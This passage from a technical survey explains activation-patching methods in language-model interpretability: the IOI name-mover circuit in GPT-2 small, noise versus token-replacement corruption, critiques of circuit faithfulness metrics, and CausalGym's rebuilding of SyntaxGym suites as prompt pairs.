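The third run holds the other heads fixed so that head 7.9 cannot change the query of head 9.9 indirectly, such as by changing head 8.10. In the fourth run, 7.9 is back to its original value, so its changed value can affect the output only through that query. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, for example, the route from 7.9 to the query of 9.9 accounts for that drop of 1.

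To measure a head's direct effect on the prediction, the researchers used the residual stream's final state as the receiver instead of a query. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The feedforward blocks were not frozen in the third run, so a "direct" effect could pass through them but not through another head.

### Twenty-six heads

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups.

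| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first *John*, record that the word before it was *John* |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second *John*, put weight on the first *John* and signal where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second *John*, put weight on the word after the first *John* and give the same signal |
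| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, collect this signal from the second *John* and steer the name movers away from the first *John* |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, put weight on *Mary* and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the last word, work against the name movers |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly replace the name movers when someone removes them |

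The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, *John*. Together, the groups find the names in the text, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the last three layers changed their behaviour and made up for the loss. They suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test the idea. Despite the small effect of ablating them, the name movers were the main source of the right answer in the intact model.

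Some of the evidence comes from outside the templates. The researchers gave the model a sequence without names or grammar, made of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. The two previous token heads put more weight on the preceding token than any other heads did. Two of the three duplicate token heads and two of the four induction heads also ranked near the top for the behaviour their names describe. The third duplicate token head did not, and the other two induction heads are less clear-cut members of their group.

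### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads are enough by ablating all the others and measuring the logit difference again. It fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of it. They call this criterion faithfulness. They left the feedforward blocks in place throughout, and the task depends on at least the first of them, since ablating that block alone gave the wrong name the higher logit on average.

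A faithful circuit can still be missing something. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will see full performance when everything else is gone. The second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch this. Let F(C) be the average logit difference of the circuit and F(M) that of the full model. For any group K of heads in the circuit, the two should remain close after both lose K:

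|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

In the example of the two identical circuits, let K be the whole circuit the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing of C, but M still performs the task with its second circuit, so the difference is large.

There are too many possible groups to try them all. The differences were small for random groups and for whole classes such as the name movers. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the difference found some groups where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these groups consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The two sides of the comparison differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so some of those heads must affect the task, at least when parts of the circuit are removed.

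A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model. It did worse than the 26-head circuit in the tests on random groups and whole classes, and equally badly in the targeted search.

A third criterion, minimality, requires each head to contribute something. All of them passed, but the test was lenient. For each head, the researchers looked for a group of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible, and the smallest contributions were about 1% of the original logit difference.

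One member of the team later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt wherever the change should make no difference if the proposed explanation is correct. About half of the logit difference remained. The team has also said that the model may use slightly different circuits for different templates, since the logit difference varies a lot between prompts and they have no good explanation for why.

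### Repeating the other name

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause more errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a short sentence before the mention of the gift, either *Mary had a good day* or *John had a good day*.

| Inserted sentence | Average logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
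|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| about the giver (*John*) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| about the recipient (*Mary*) | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The two inserted sentences differ only in the name, so the extra length cannot explain the errors. This part of the study is much like a behavioural minimal-pair test, except that the researchers derived the contrast from a hypothesis about the network's internals.

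The prediction was only partly correct. When both names occur twice, the simple procedure gives no answer, but the model preferred the right name in about three quarters of the prompts. *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, another forum post, makes the same point about repeated recipients. Wang and colleagues note that the S-inhibition heads also put weight on the second *Mary* in these prompts, which their account of the circuit does not cover.

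### Crossing name and position

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from *John*. They could do this by passing on either the name itself ("avoid *John*") or the position where it first occurred ("avoid the second of the two names"). These signals agree in any one prompt, so to separate them Wang and colleagues needed source prompts in which the signals point in different directions. They describe six sets of such prompts in an appendix.

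The model always runs on the original prompt, *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The researchers replace only the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, using the same heads' outputs on one of the source prompts below. Position is +1 if the repeated name first appears in the same place as in the original, and −1 if it first appears where the other name was. Name is +1 if the repeated name is still *John*, −1 if it is *Mary*, and 0 if it is someone else.

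| Names in the source prompt | Position | Name | Logit difference, *Mary* − *John* | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mary and John … John* (the original) | +1 | +1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| *Anna and Tom … Tom* | +1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| *John and Mary … Mary* | +1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| *John and Mary … John* | −1 | +1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| *Tom and Anna … Tom* | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| *Mary and John … Mary* | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

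When only the position is reversed (fourth row), the model prefers *John*, the wrong name. When only the name is reversed (third row), it still prefers *Mary*, though by a smaller margin. With both reversed, *John* becomes more than 20 times as probable as *Mary*. The last column comes from the formula that the researchers fitted to these six numbers:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

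We can recover the coefficients by hand. Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the name is the original one, by 4.41 when it is random and by 4.93 when it is reversed, an average of 4.63. Position changes by 2, from +1 to −1, so its coefficient is half that average, or 2.31. The same calculation for the name gives 1.78 and 2.17, and half their average is 0.99.

Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the baseline. All six measured values are above the formula's, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of about 0.28 to the formula would reduce the average error from 0.28 to 0.10. Parts of the model other than the S-inhibition heads may slightly favour the right name, whatever these heads contribute.

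Psycholinguists call this a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. SyntaxGym's garden-path suites use the same design to test for an interaction between the two factors, measured as a difference of differences. In the name experiment, the interaction is the effect of position with the original name minus its effect with the reversed name, 4.54 − 4.93 = −0.39. This is small compared with the effects themselves, so the two signals are roughly additive.

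However, SyntaxGym varies the text that the model reads, while Wang and colleagues keep that text fixed and vary what four heads contribute. If they had only run the model on the six source prompts, it would have preferred *Mary* whenever *John* was the repeated name and *John* whenever *Mary* was, regardless of the order of the names, so position would have seemed irrelevant. Position turns out to be the stronger of the two signals only when the heads receive a position that contradicts the text.

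The team then traced the position signal to its source by patching the duplicate token and induction heads. Reversing the position there caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of the effect. The signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of the name, not their absolute positions, because adding words at the start of the source prompts left the logit difference at 3.57.

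### Compared with grammaticality pairs

The grid for *key* and *keys* has an equivalent for names, but with a third row.

| Prompt | *Mary* | *John* |
|---|---|---|
| *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* | sensible | odd |
| *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to* | odd | sensible |
| *When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to* | odd | odd |

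As in a grammaticality test, the researchers compare two candidate words after the same context, and the score on the intact model is a comparison within the first row. But it is hard to call this a test of grammar. If both mentions of *John* referred to the same person, English would normally require *himself*, so grammar does count against *John* to some extent. The sentence is still acceptable if two people are called John, and the study does not compare *John* with *himself*.

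The first two rows differ in one word and have opposite answers, like the prompt pairs that Finlayson and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues used this contrast in the last of the six signal sets, but for path patching and ablation they used the third row, where all three names are new, so neither candidate appears in the text.

This choice affects how far patching can shift the logit difference. In the agreement experiments, the total shift was the sum of two margins, one for each prompt. The same is true of the first two rows here, where by symmetry the shift should be about 3.56 + 3.56 = 7.1. The ABC prompts favor neither *Mary* nor *John*, so their logit difference should average about zero, and the shift is only 3.56. Replacing every activation with its ABC value would remove the model's preference, whereas using the values from the second row would reverse it.

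The ABC prompts also have the advantage that all their names are new, so the activations start to differ at the first name. The first two rows are identical up to *store*, and so are their activations. The previous token heads act right after the first mention of a name, so patching them there from the second row would change nothing. However, the ABC prompts change more than one thing. A head may respond to the new names, to the missing repetition or to both, so the researchers needed the six additional sets to distinguish name from position.

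Recent work has also used pairs in which each prompt has a different correct answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the two prompts differ only in the repeated name, and in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), they use the same template with the two names swapped.

### The evidence for descent

Like the earlier test suites, the name prompts come from templates filled with short word lists, balance the order or number of the nouns, and are used to compare two candidate words. If the prompts were derived from those suites, there would probably be some trace of the suites in the study or in what the researchers have said about it.

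The first version of the paper, from 2022, cites the gender-bias study of Vig and colleagues, the 2021 paper on causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues, and a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues used patching to locate factual knowledge in GPT models. It does not cite the Wikipedia test of Linzen and colleagues, the Marvin and Linzen suite, BLiMP or SyntaxGym. It also omits Finlayson and colleagues, who had swapped activations in GPT-2 between matched prompts a year earlier, and the LSTM experiments of Giulianelli and of Lakretz.

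Four of the paper's references have Chris Olah as an author, including a 2020 article on image-recognition networks that introduced circuits as an object of study and a 2022 paper on induction heads. Much of the paper's vocabulary comes from this work, which developed largely separately from research on syntax.

The published abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads instead of the earlier 26 and describes the task as one "that requires logical reasoning". It names causal interventions and projections as the methods and does not present the task as a test of grammar.

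The researchers said they chose the task because they wanted a behaviour with clear, algorithm-like steps, which they expected to be easier to trace to distinct parts of a network. They called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best. They also wrote that patching works particularly well on prompts with a fixed schema, since it is easy to generate many of them and to know what the model should do. These are good reasons for using templates, and a researcher could arrive at them without having seen a syntactic test suite.

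Subject-verb agreement does come up in a public request for ideas from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the team did the work. The request, published while the paper was still forthcoming, asked readers to suggest other behaviours of GPT-2 small to study. One of its examples is *The keys to the cabinet*, with the remark that the model continues with *are* despite the singular *cabinet*. Linzen and colleagues had used a very similar sentence in 2016, so people at Redwood knew the classic agreement problem before the paper came out. But they credit the example to a colleague, Nate Thomas, and mention no linguistic research. They list it with acronyms, email addresses and citation numbers as another behaviour to explain, and nothing connects the example to the design of the name prompts.

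The selection criteria in the request also differ from those of the syntactic tests. A suitable task had to occur naturally in the model's training text, follow a simple heuristic, and be something GPT-2 small could already do. For IOI, the heuristic was to fill in the name that had occurred only once. Gulordava and colleagues, by contrast, used nonsense sentences, which hardly ever occur in real text, to find out whether a model had learned more than simple heuristics. Syntactic tests are meant to show whether a model has an ability, and their results are most informative when some models fail. Redwood wanted abilities that the model certainly had, so that it could study how they worked.

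In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda went through the paper with three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien. His list of ideas for further research includes applying the method to grammatical rules, such as verb conjugation and the choice of pronouns. Researchers studying agreement had by then been swapping activations for more than a year.

Informal influence is still possible. Researchers often pick up an experimental design without remembering where they first saw it, and a reference list includes only what they chose to acknowledge. Yonatan Belinkov also co-wrote the gender-bias study, the agreement study of Finlayson and colleagues, and the study of factual knowledge by Meng and colleagues, so two of the three patching papers that Wang and colleagues cite share an author with the agreement work.

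The citations lead back to agreement research in two steps. Wang and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues, who in turn cite the experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues nudged an LSTM towards the right verb. The three papers share the idea of changing an activation and observing the output. The suites of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences enter this chain only as the way Giulianelli and colleagues measured their success.

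## Choosing the corrupted prompt, 2022 to 2026

A patching experiment needs an input on which the model lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues made theirs by putting three new names into the text. Earlier in 2022, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues had kept the same text and added random noise to the relevant words. They called the runs without and with noise "clean" and "corrupted", and later researchers applied these terms to pairs of ordinary prompts.

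### Three runs on one fact

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, looks up facts. One of their prompts is *The Space Needle is in downtown*, which should continue with *Seattle*. They ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands, and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add a random number to every entry of the word vectors for the subject, *Space Needle*, before the first layer. The random numbers have a standard deviation three times that of ordinary word vectors.
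3. In the restored run, the input is as noisy as before, but at one position and layer they put back the vector from the clean run and let the computation continue.

If P is the probability of the correct answer, the effects are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

These are plain differences, like Pearl's, whereas Vig and colleagues used a proportional change. Meng and colleagues averaged them across 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop.

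A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have computed at that token, so this result does not show which component produced the effect. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of feedforward blocks and attention layers separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, but restoring ten neighbouring feedforward blocks raised the probability by up to 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with only 1.6 for ten attention layers. The researchers also restored a vector while holding the feedforward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the feedforward blocks in between use the subject's name to retrieve facts about the subject.

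Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt, without the need for another landmark whose name has the same number of tokens. But the noisy input does not correspond to any text, so it has no answer of its own to compare with *Seattle*. To check whether the kind of noise mattered, Meng and colleagues tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real word vectors, and noise from a uniform distribution. They saw similar patterns with smaller effects. With a third of the usual standard deviation, the total effect became too small to be useful. Because these tests all used noise, they could not show what would happen with a real second prompt.

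### Noise or another landmark

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Their alternative to noise, symmetric token replacement, swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, for example changing *The Eiffel Tower is in* to *The Colosseum is in*. They made 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts and ran GPT-2 XL with both methods, keeping the noise at three standard deviations.

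They restored five neighbouring feedforward blocks at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was much weaker, whether they measured the probability of the right answer or the logit difference between the two answers. Across different numbers of blocks, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

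Two other choices had made the 2022 result look sharper. One was restoring ten blocks at once, which gave a peak 1.59 times as high as restoring the same blocks one by one and adding up the effects. The other was measuring probability rather than logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda used replacement, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times as much in logit difference.

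They do not conclude that noise exaggerates in general, because replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper on addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and Nanda then tested the name task on GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. They corrupted only the second *John*, either with noise or by replacing it with *Mary*. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. These results are for the probability of *Mary*. The group sizes leave out the backup heads and the less clear-cut members of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

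| Group | Heads in the group | Found with noise | Found with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. Replacement missed one negative name mover because the effect was measured in probability. After the replacement, the model gives *Mary* a probability of only 3%, so a head that works against *Mary* can lower it by 3 points at most. The missed head lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below the threshold of 2.7. With noise, *Mary* starts at 13%, so its probability can fall further. A logit difference has no such floor, and with that measure both methods found both negative heads. They also found equal numbers of heads in four of the five groups, so much of the disagreement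 in the table comes from measuring probability.

In another task, the two methods gave different results even when both used the logit difference. GPT-2 small reads a text such as *The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17* and should continue with a number above 45. For the corrupted prompt, Zhang and Nanda either replaced *45* with *01* or added noise to it. Replacement found five heads, four of which other researchers had already found with more elaborate methods. Noise found eight, including only two of those four.

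### What noise does to the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which stops their components from working normally. On clean prompts, the name movers, heads that copy whichever name they attend to, put an average attention weight of 0.58 on *Mary*. After the replacement, they put a similar weight on *John* instead. After noise, they split their weight between *Mary* (0.26) and *John* (0.21).

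The split is weak evidence of damage. An undamaged name mover would presumably produce the same split if nothing in the text indicated which name to avoid, as in *When Mary and John went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to*. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from *John*, gives better evidence. On a scale from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), this brought the logit difference to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. With noise, the name movers were getting the right signal again and still did not recover, so the noise must also have reached the output by another route. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and recommend replacement wherever the tokens allow it.

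Researchers have since used both name substitutions and noise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) keeps the three runs but replaces *Michael Jordan* with *Pelé*, which changes the sport from basketball to soccer. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that year that researchers had largely stopped using noise, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still adds it at three standard deviations.

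### Restoring and breaking

The experiments above copy clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the right answer. Wang and colleagues mostly copied corrupted activations into a clean run to see what disrupts that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method "denoising" and the second "noising", even when the corrupted prompt is ordinary text with no added noise. The two methods give different results when components depend on each other or can take over for each other.

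Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate dependence with an imaginary model that completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. One attention head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a neuron there raises the logit of *Prize* only if it receives both words. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

Suppose we copy clean activations into the corrupted run, one component at a time. Restoring the head's output doesn't bring back *Prize*, because *Peace* is still missing, and restoring the vector for *Peace* doesn't either, because *Nobel* is missing. Only restoring the neuron does. If we instead copy corrupted activations into the clean run, overwriting any one of the three destroys the prediction, so we find them all.

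Restoring components one at a time can reveal backups that breaking them one at a time would miss. Suppose two name-mover heads both copy *Mary*, and either is enough. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back *Mary*, so we find both by trying them in turn. Breaking one in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works.

| The output depends on | Copy one clean activation into the corrupted run | Copy one corrupted activation into the clean run |
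|---|---|---|
| A and B together | no change | the behaviour breaks |
| either A or B | the behaviour returns | no change |

In real models, the backup is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what a missing one had contributed. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and other components make up 2.1 of that, breaking the head lowers the logit difference by 0.9, which is still easy to see.

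When the corrupted prompt has its own answer, a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial restoration. On *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to*, the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John* starts at about −3.5, and a complete restoration raises it to +3.5. A patch that damages the model so that both names have equal logits brings the difference to 0, which would count as half restored. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names' logits separately.

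### Changing a different name

Zhang and Nanda repeated their name experiment but changed the first two names instead of the second *John*. They kept the same model, clean prompts and threshold. The table shows their results with replacement and the logit difference.

| Corrupted prompt | Name movers | Negative name movers | S-inhibition heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to* | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
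| *When Anna and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to* | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

The prompt with two mentions of *Mary* keeps both original names and changes only which one is repeated. The S-inhibition heads carry that information, so restoring them can reverse the prediction. In the prompt about Anna and Tom, restoring an S-inhibition head can still steer the name movers away from a position, but there is no *Mary* for them to copy. Restoring a name mover's own output does help, because that output already favours *Mary*.

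Researchers who each used only one prompt might describe different parts of the same computation. One who used the prompt with two *Marys* might describe a circuit that detects repetition, and one who used the prompt with Anna and Tom might describe a circuit that copies names.

Patching misses whatever the two prompts have in common, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing a finished circuit with a wide range of changes to the prompt. They recommend small changes for finding components, because these make it easier to tell what each component tracks.

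### Testing the name circuit again

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over the ABC prompts, in which all three names are new. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

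Scores rose when they removed individual connections between components rather than whole heads. The median was then well over 100%, which is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Scores fell when they used activations from a single ABC prompt instead of the average. Averaging over more ABC prompts also raised scores. Prompts that begin *John and Mary* scored higher than those that begin *Mary and John*, with *John* as the giver in both.

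The order of the arithmetic also affected the circuit's score. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

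Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that often no choice is clearly correct, because the replacement values help to define the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the step that produces this information to pass the test. Averages over ABC prompts already contain it, because a name comes next in those prompts too. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had already pointed out that some projects used zeros, some averages and some activations from another input. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those of Vig, Meng and Wang, and found that no two had made all the same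 choices.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the clean prompts instead. They added a sentence or two so that the recipient's name also occurred more than once, and measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Added text | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
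| none | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| *Mary was happy.* | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| *Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench.* | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model became less sure of *Mary*, but the circuit hardly did. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the test. In the original prompts, only the second *John* matters to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes only the connections from that word to those heads. The test replaces all other connections with averages. In the longer prompts, the circuit therefore detects the repetition of *John* but not of *Mary*. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention weight between the second *Mary* and the second *John*.

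They then searched for a new circuit on each kind of longer prompt. Both new circuits contained all the original heads and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original circuit. The remaining connections came from the added words. The heads therefore seem to do similar work on all three kinds of prompt, but the original circuit lacks connections that the model uses when both names are repeated. These missing connections were not apparent from the circuit's score of 0.90 on the original prompts.

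The exact wording may also matter. Wang and colleagues had measured a logit difference of 1.23 after adding *Mary had a good day*, compared with 2.12 here for *Mary was happy*, but the two teams also used different templates.

Descriptions of single heads can be just as specific to the prompts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head in the small model Pythia-160M that an earlier study of the name task had called a previous token head. On 150 samples of general text, the head put the most weight on the previous token only 42% of the time. The label could still be right for the name prompts, but it does not describe the head's general behavior.

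### Confounds in sentences and in prompts

Researchers who wrote test sentences had faced similar problems. Scores on Marvin and Linzen's polarity pairs, for example, partly reflected the frequency of the opening words. A corrupted prompt that changes two things at once, as the ABC prompts do, similarly makes it unclear which change a component responds to.

Such confounds are harder to catch in patching. BLiMP could check its pairs against people's judgements, but people have no intuitions about which attention heads should matter.

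A word that should not matter can also distort the results, as the verb did in Marvin and Linzen's agreement tests. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 name prompts in which the gift was one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with *the keys*, but on only 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for *the keys* stayed between 75% and 93% when they regenerated the prompts with different random choices.

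Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected an activation pattern that an automatic tool had labelled as being about cryptographic keys. It was strongly active on these prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% when they removed it. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation for the low accuracy. They let the model continue the text freely and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. *The keys to* often continues with *the*, as in *the keys to the car*, and a model that writes *the* may still assign *Mary* a higher probability than *John*. Comparing the two names' logits would show whether it does.

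Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend reporting results separately for each object, or leaving out objects whose names have another common meaning.

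## Syntactic test suites rebuilt as prompt pairs, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who need matched prompts can write new templates, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task, or start from sentences that linguists have already matched. SyntaxGym is an obvious source because the sentences in each item line up region by region. But when Arora and colleagues built CausalGym in 2024, they gave two reasons why SyntaxGym's suites do not work for patching without changes. First, many of the sentences are deliberately ungrammatical, and studying how a model turns a difference in its input into a difference in its output requires two grammatical sentences. Second, each suite has fewer than 50 items, while some of the methods they wanted to compare need hundreds of examples for training and more for testing.

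Arora and colleagues thought that psycholinguists had extensive tests of language models but had neglected the models' internal mechanisms, while interpretability researchers had methods for studying those mechanisms but had tried them out on one-off datasets.

### From test item to template

In SyntaxGym's agreement items, the second noun always has the opposite number from the subject, so a vector copied from the end of one prompt to the end of the other would carry the number of both nouns. Arora and colleagues therefore kept the second noun the same in both prompts, pairing *The author near the senators* (followed by *is*) with *The authors near the senators* (followed by *are*).

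To get more examples, the researchers treated the regions as slots in a template. A program fills the subject slot with a singular noun in one prompt and a plural noun in the other, chooses the verb forms to match, and fills the remaining slots with the same words in both. If a suite's items supply 20 subjects, 4 prepositions and 20 second nouns, combining them gives 1,600 pairs. The researchers removed by hand any options that would have produced doubtful sentences.

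Arora and colleagues chose SyntaxGym over BLiMP, which has far more sentences, because they needed pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature, and SyntaxGym already had both versions. BLiMP pairs *These casseroles disgust Kayla* with the ungrammatical *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*, and has no matching sentence about *this casserole*.

CausalGym has 29 tasks. The first release of SyntaxGym had 33 suites. Arora and colleagues dropped two on centre embedding because they could not make pairs of grammatical sentences from them. They merged six suites on reflexives into three and added a task on gender, in which the expected next word is *he* after *John walked because* and *she* after *Jane walked because*.

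| Group | Tasks | Example of a prompt pair | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | *The guard / guards behind the managers* | *is / are* |
| Reflexives and polarity items | 7 | *No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has* | *ever / never* |
| Garden paths | 6 | *The infant who was brought / brought the sandwich from the kitchen* | *by* / full stop |
| Expecting a main clause | 4 | *While the / The lawyers lost the plans* | *they* / full stop |
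| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | *I know that / what the uncle grabbed* | *him* / full stop |

To score a swap, they compare the odds of the two candidate words before and after it. Let *b* be the base prompt, *The author near the senators*, and let P* be the probability after the swap:

log odds-ratio = ln [ P(*is* | *b*) / P(*are* | *b*) × P*(*are* | *b*) / P*(*is* | *b*) ]

If *is* is four times as probable as *are* before the swap, and *are* is twice as probable as *is* afterwards, the score is ln (4 × 2), or about 2.1. The score equals the fall in the logit difference, so a swap that changes nothing scores 0. It also equals the logarithm of 1 plus the indirect effect, as Finlayson and colleagues measured it.

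### A direction that can do too much

Most of the experiments in CausalGym do not copy a whole vector. They copy only its extent along one direction *a*, on the assumption that a model stores a two-way feature such as number along a single direction. If *b* and *s* now stand for the vectors from the base and source prompts at the same layer and word, and *a* has length 1, the new vector is

*b*′ = *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*) *a*

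The swap changes nothing at right angles to *a*. Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing *a*. A linear probe takes *a* from the weights of a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns *a* from the model's output, adjusting it to make the source prompt's word as probable as possible after the swap. The other choices include the difference between the two groups' average vectors and, as a baseline, a random direction.

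The researchers trained each method on 200 pairs per task, using every pair in both directions, and measured the effect on another 50. They tested nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took the average effect in the region of the sentence where swaps had the largest average effect, then averaged these values over layers and tasks. These are the results for six of the nine models.

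| Parameters | Task accuracy | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 62% | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 77% | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160 million | 82% | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 410 million | 86% | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 86% | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 89% | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

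DAS had by far the largest effect at every size. But it is the only one of the seven methods with access to the model's output during training, so it might succeed even where the model has no mechanism to find. To check this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two candidate words with *dog* and *give*. In the gender task, for instance, a successful swap now had to turn *dog* into *give* instead of *he* into *she*, a link with no basis in English grammar. Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. By this measure, DAS led only in the three smallest models, and the probe led in the other six. The probe's selectivity is higher than its raw effect, which means its swaps on average pushed the arbitrary words in the opposite direction.

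The problem is clearer in the smallest model's results on individual tasks. On the *ever*/*never* task from the table above, the model was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole vector from the source prompt had an effect of 0.10, but swapping only the direction that DAS had learned had an effect of 5.50.

Changing a vector along one direction can alter a model's prediction even when replacing the whole vector does not. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 after *No* and −1 after *The*, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 after both words, but changing it would change the prediction. Replacing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) therefore has no effect. But if *a* points halfway between the two axes, the formula turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which changes the second number and so the prediction. The learned direction has made the second number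 depend on the first, though the model itself does not link them. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect even in a model with its initial random weights.

### Changes during training

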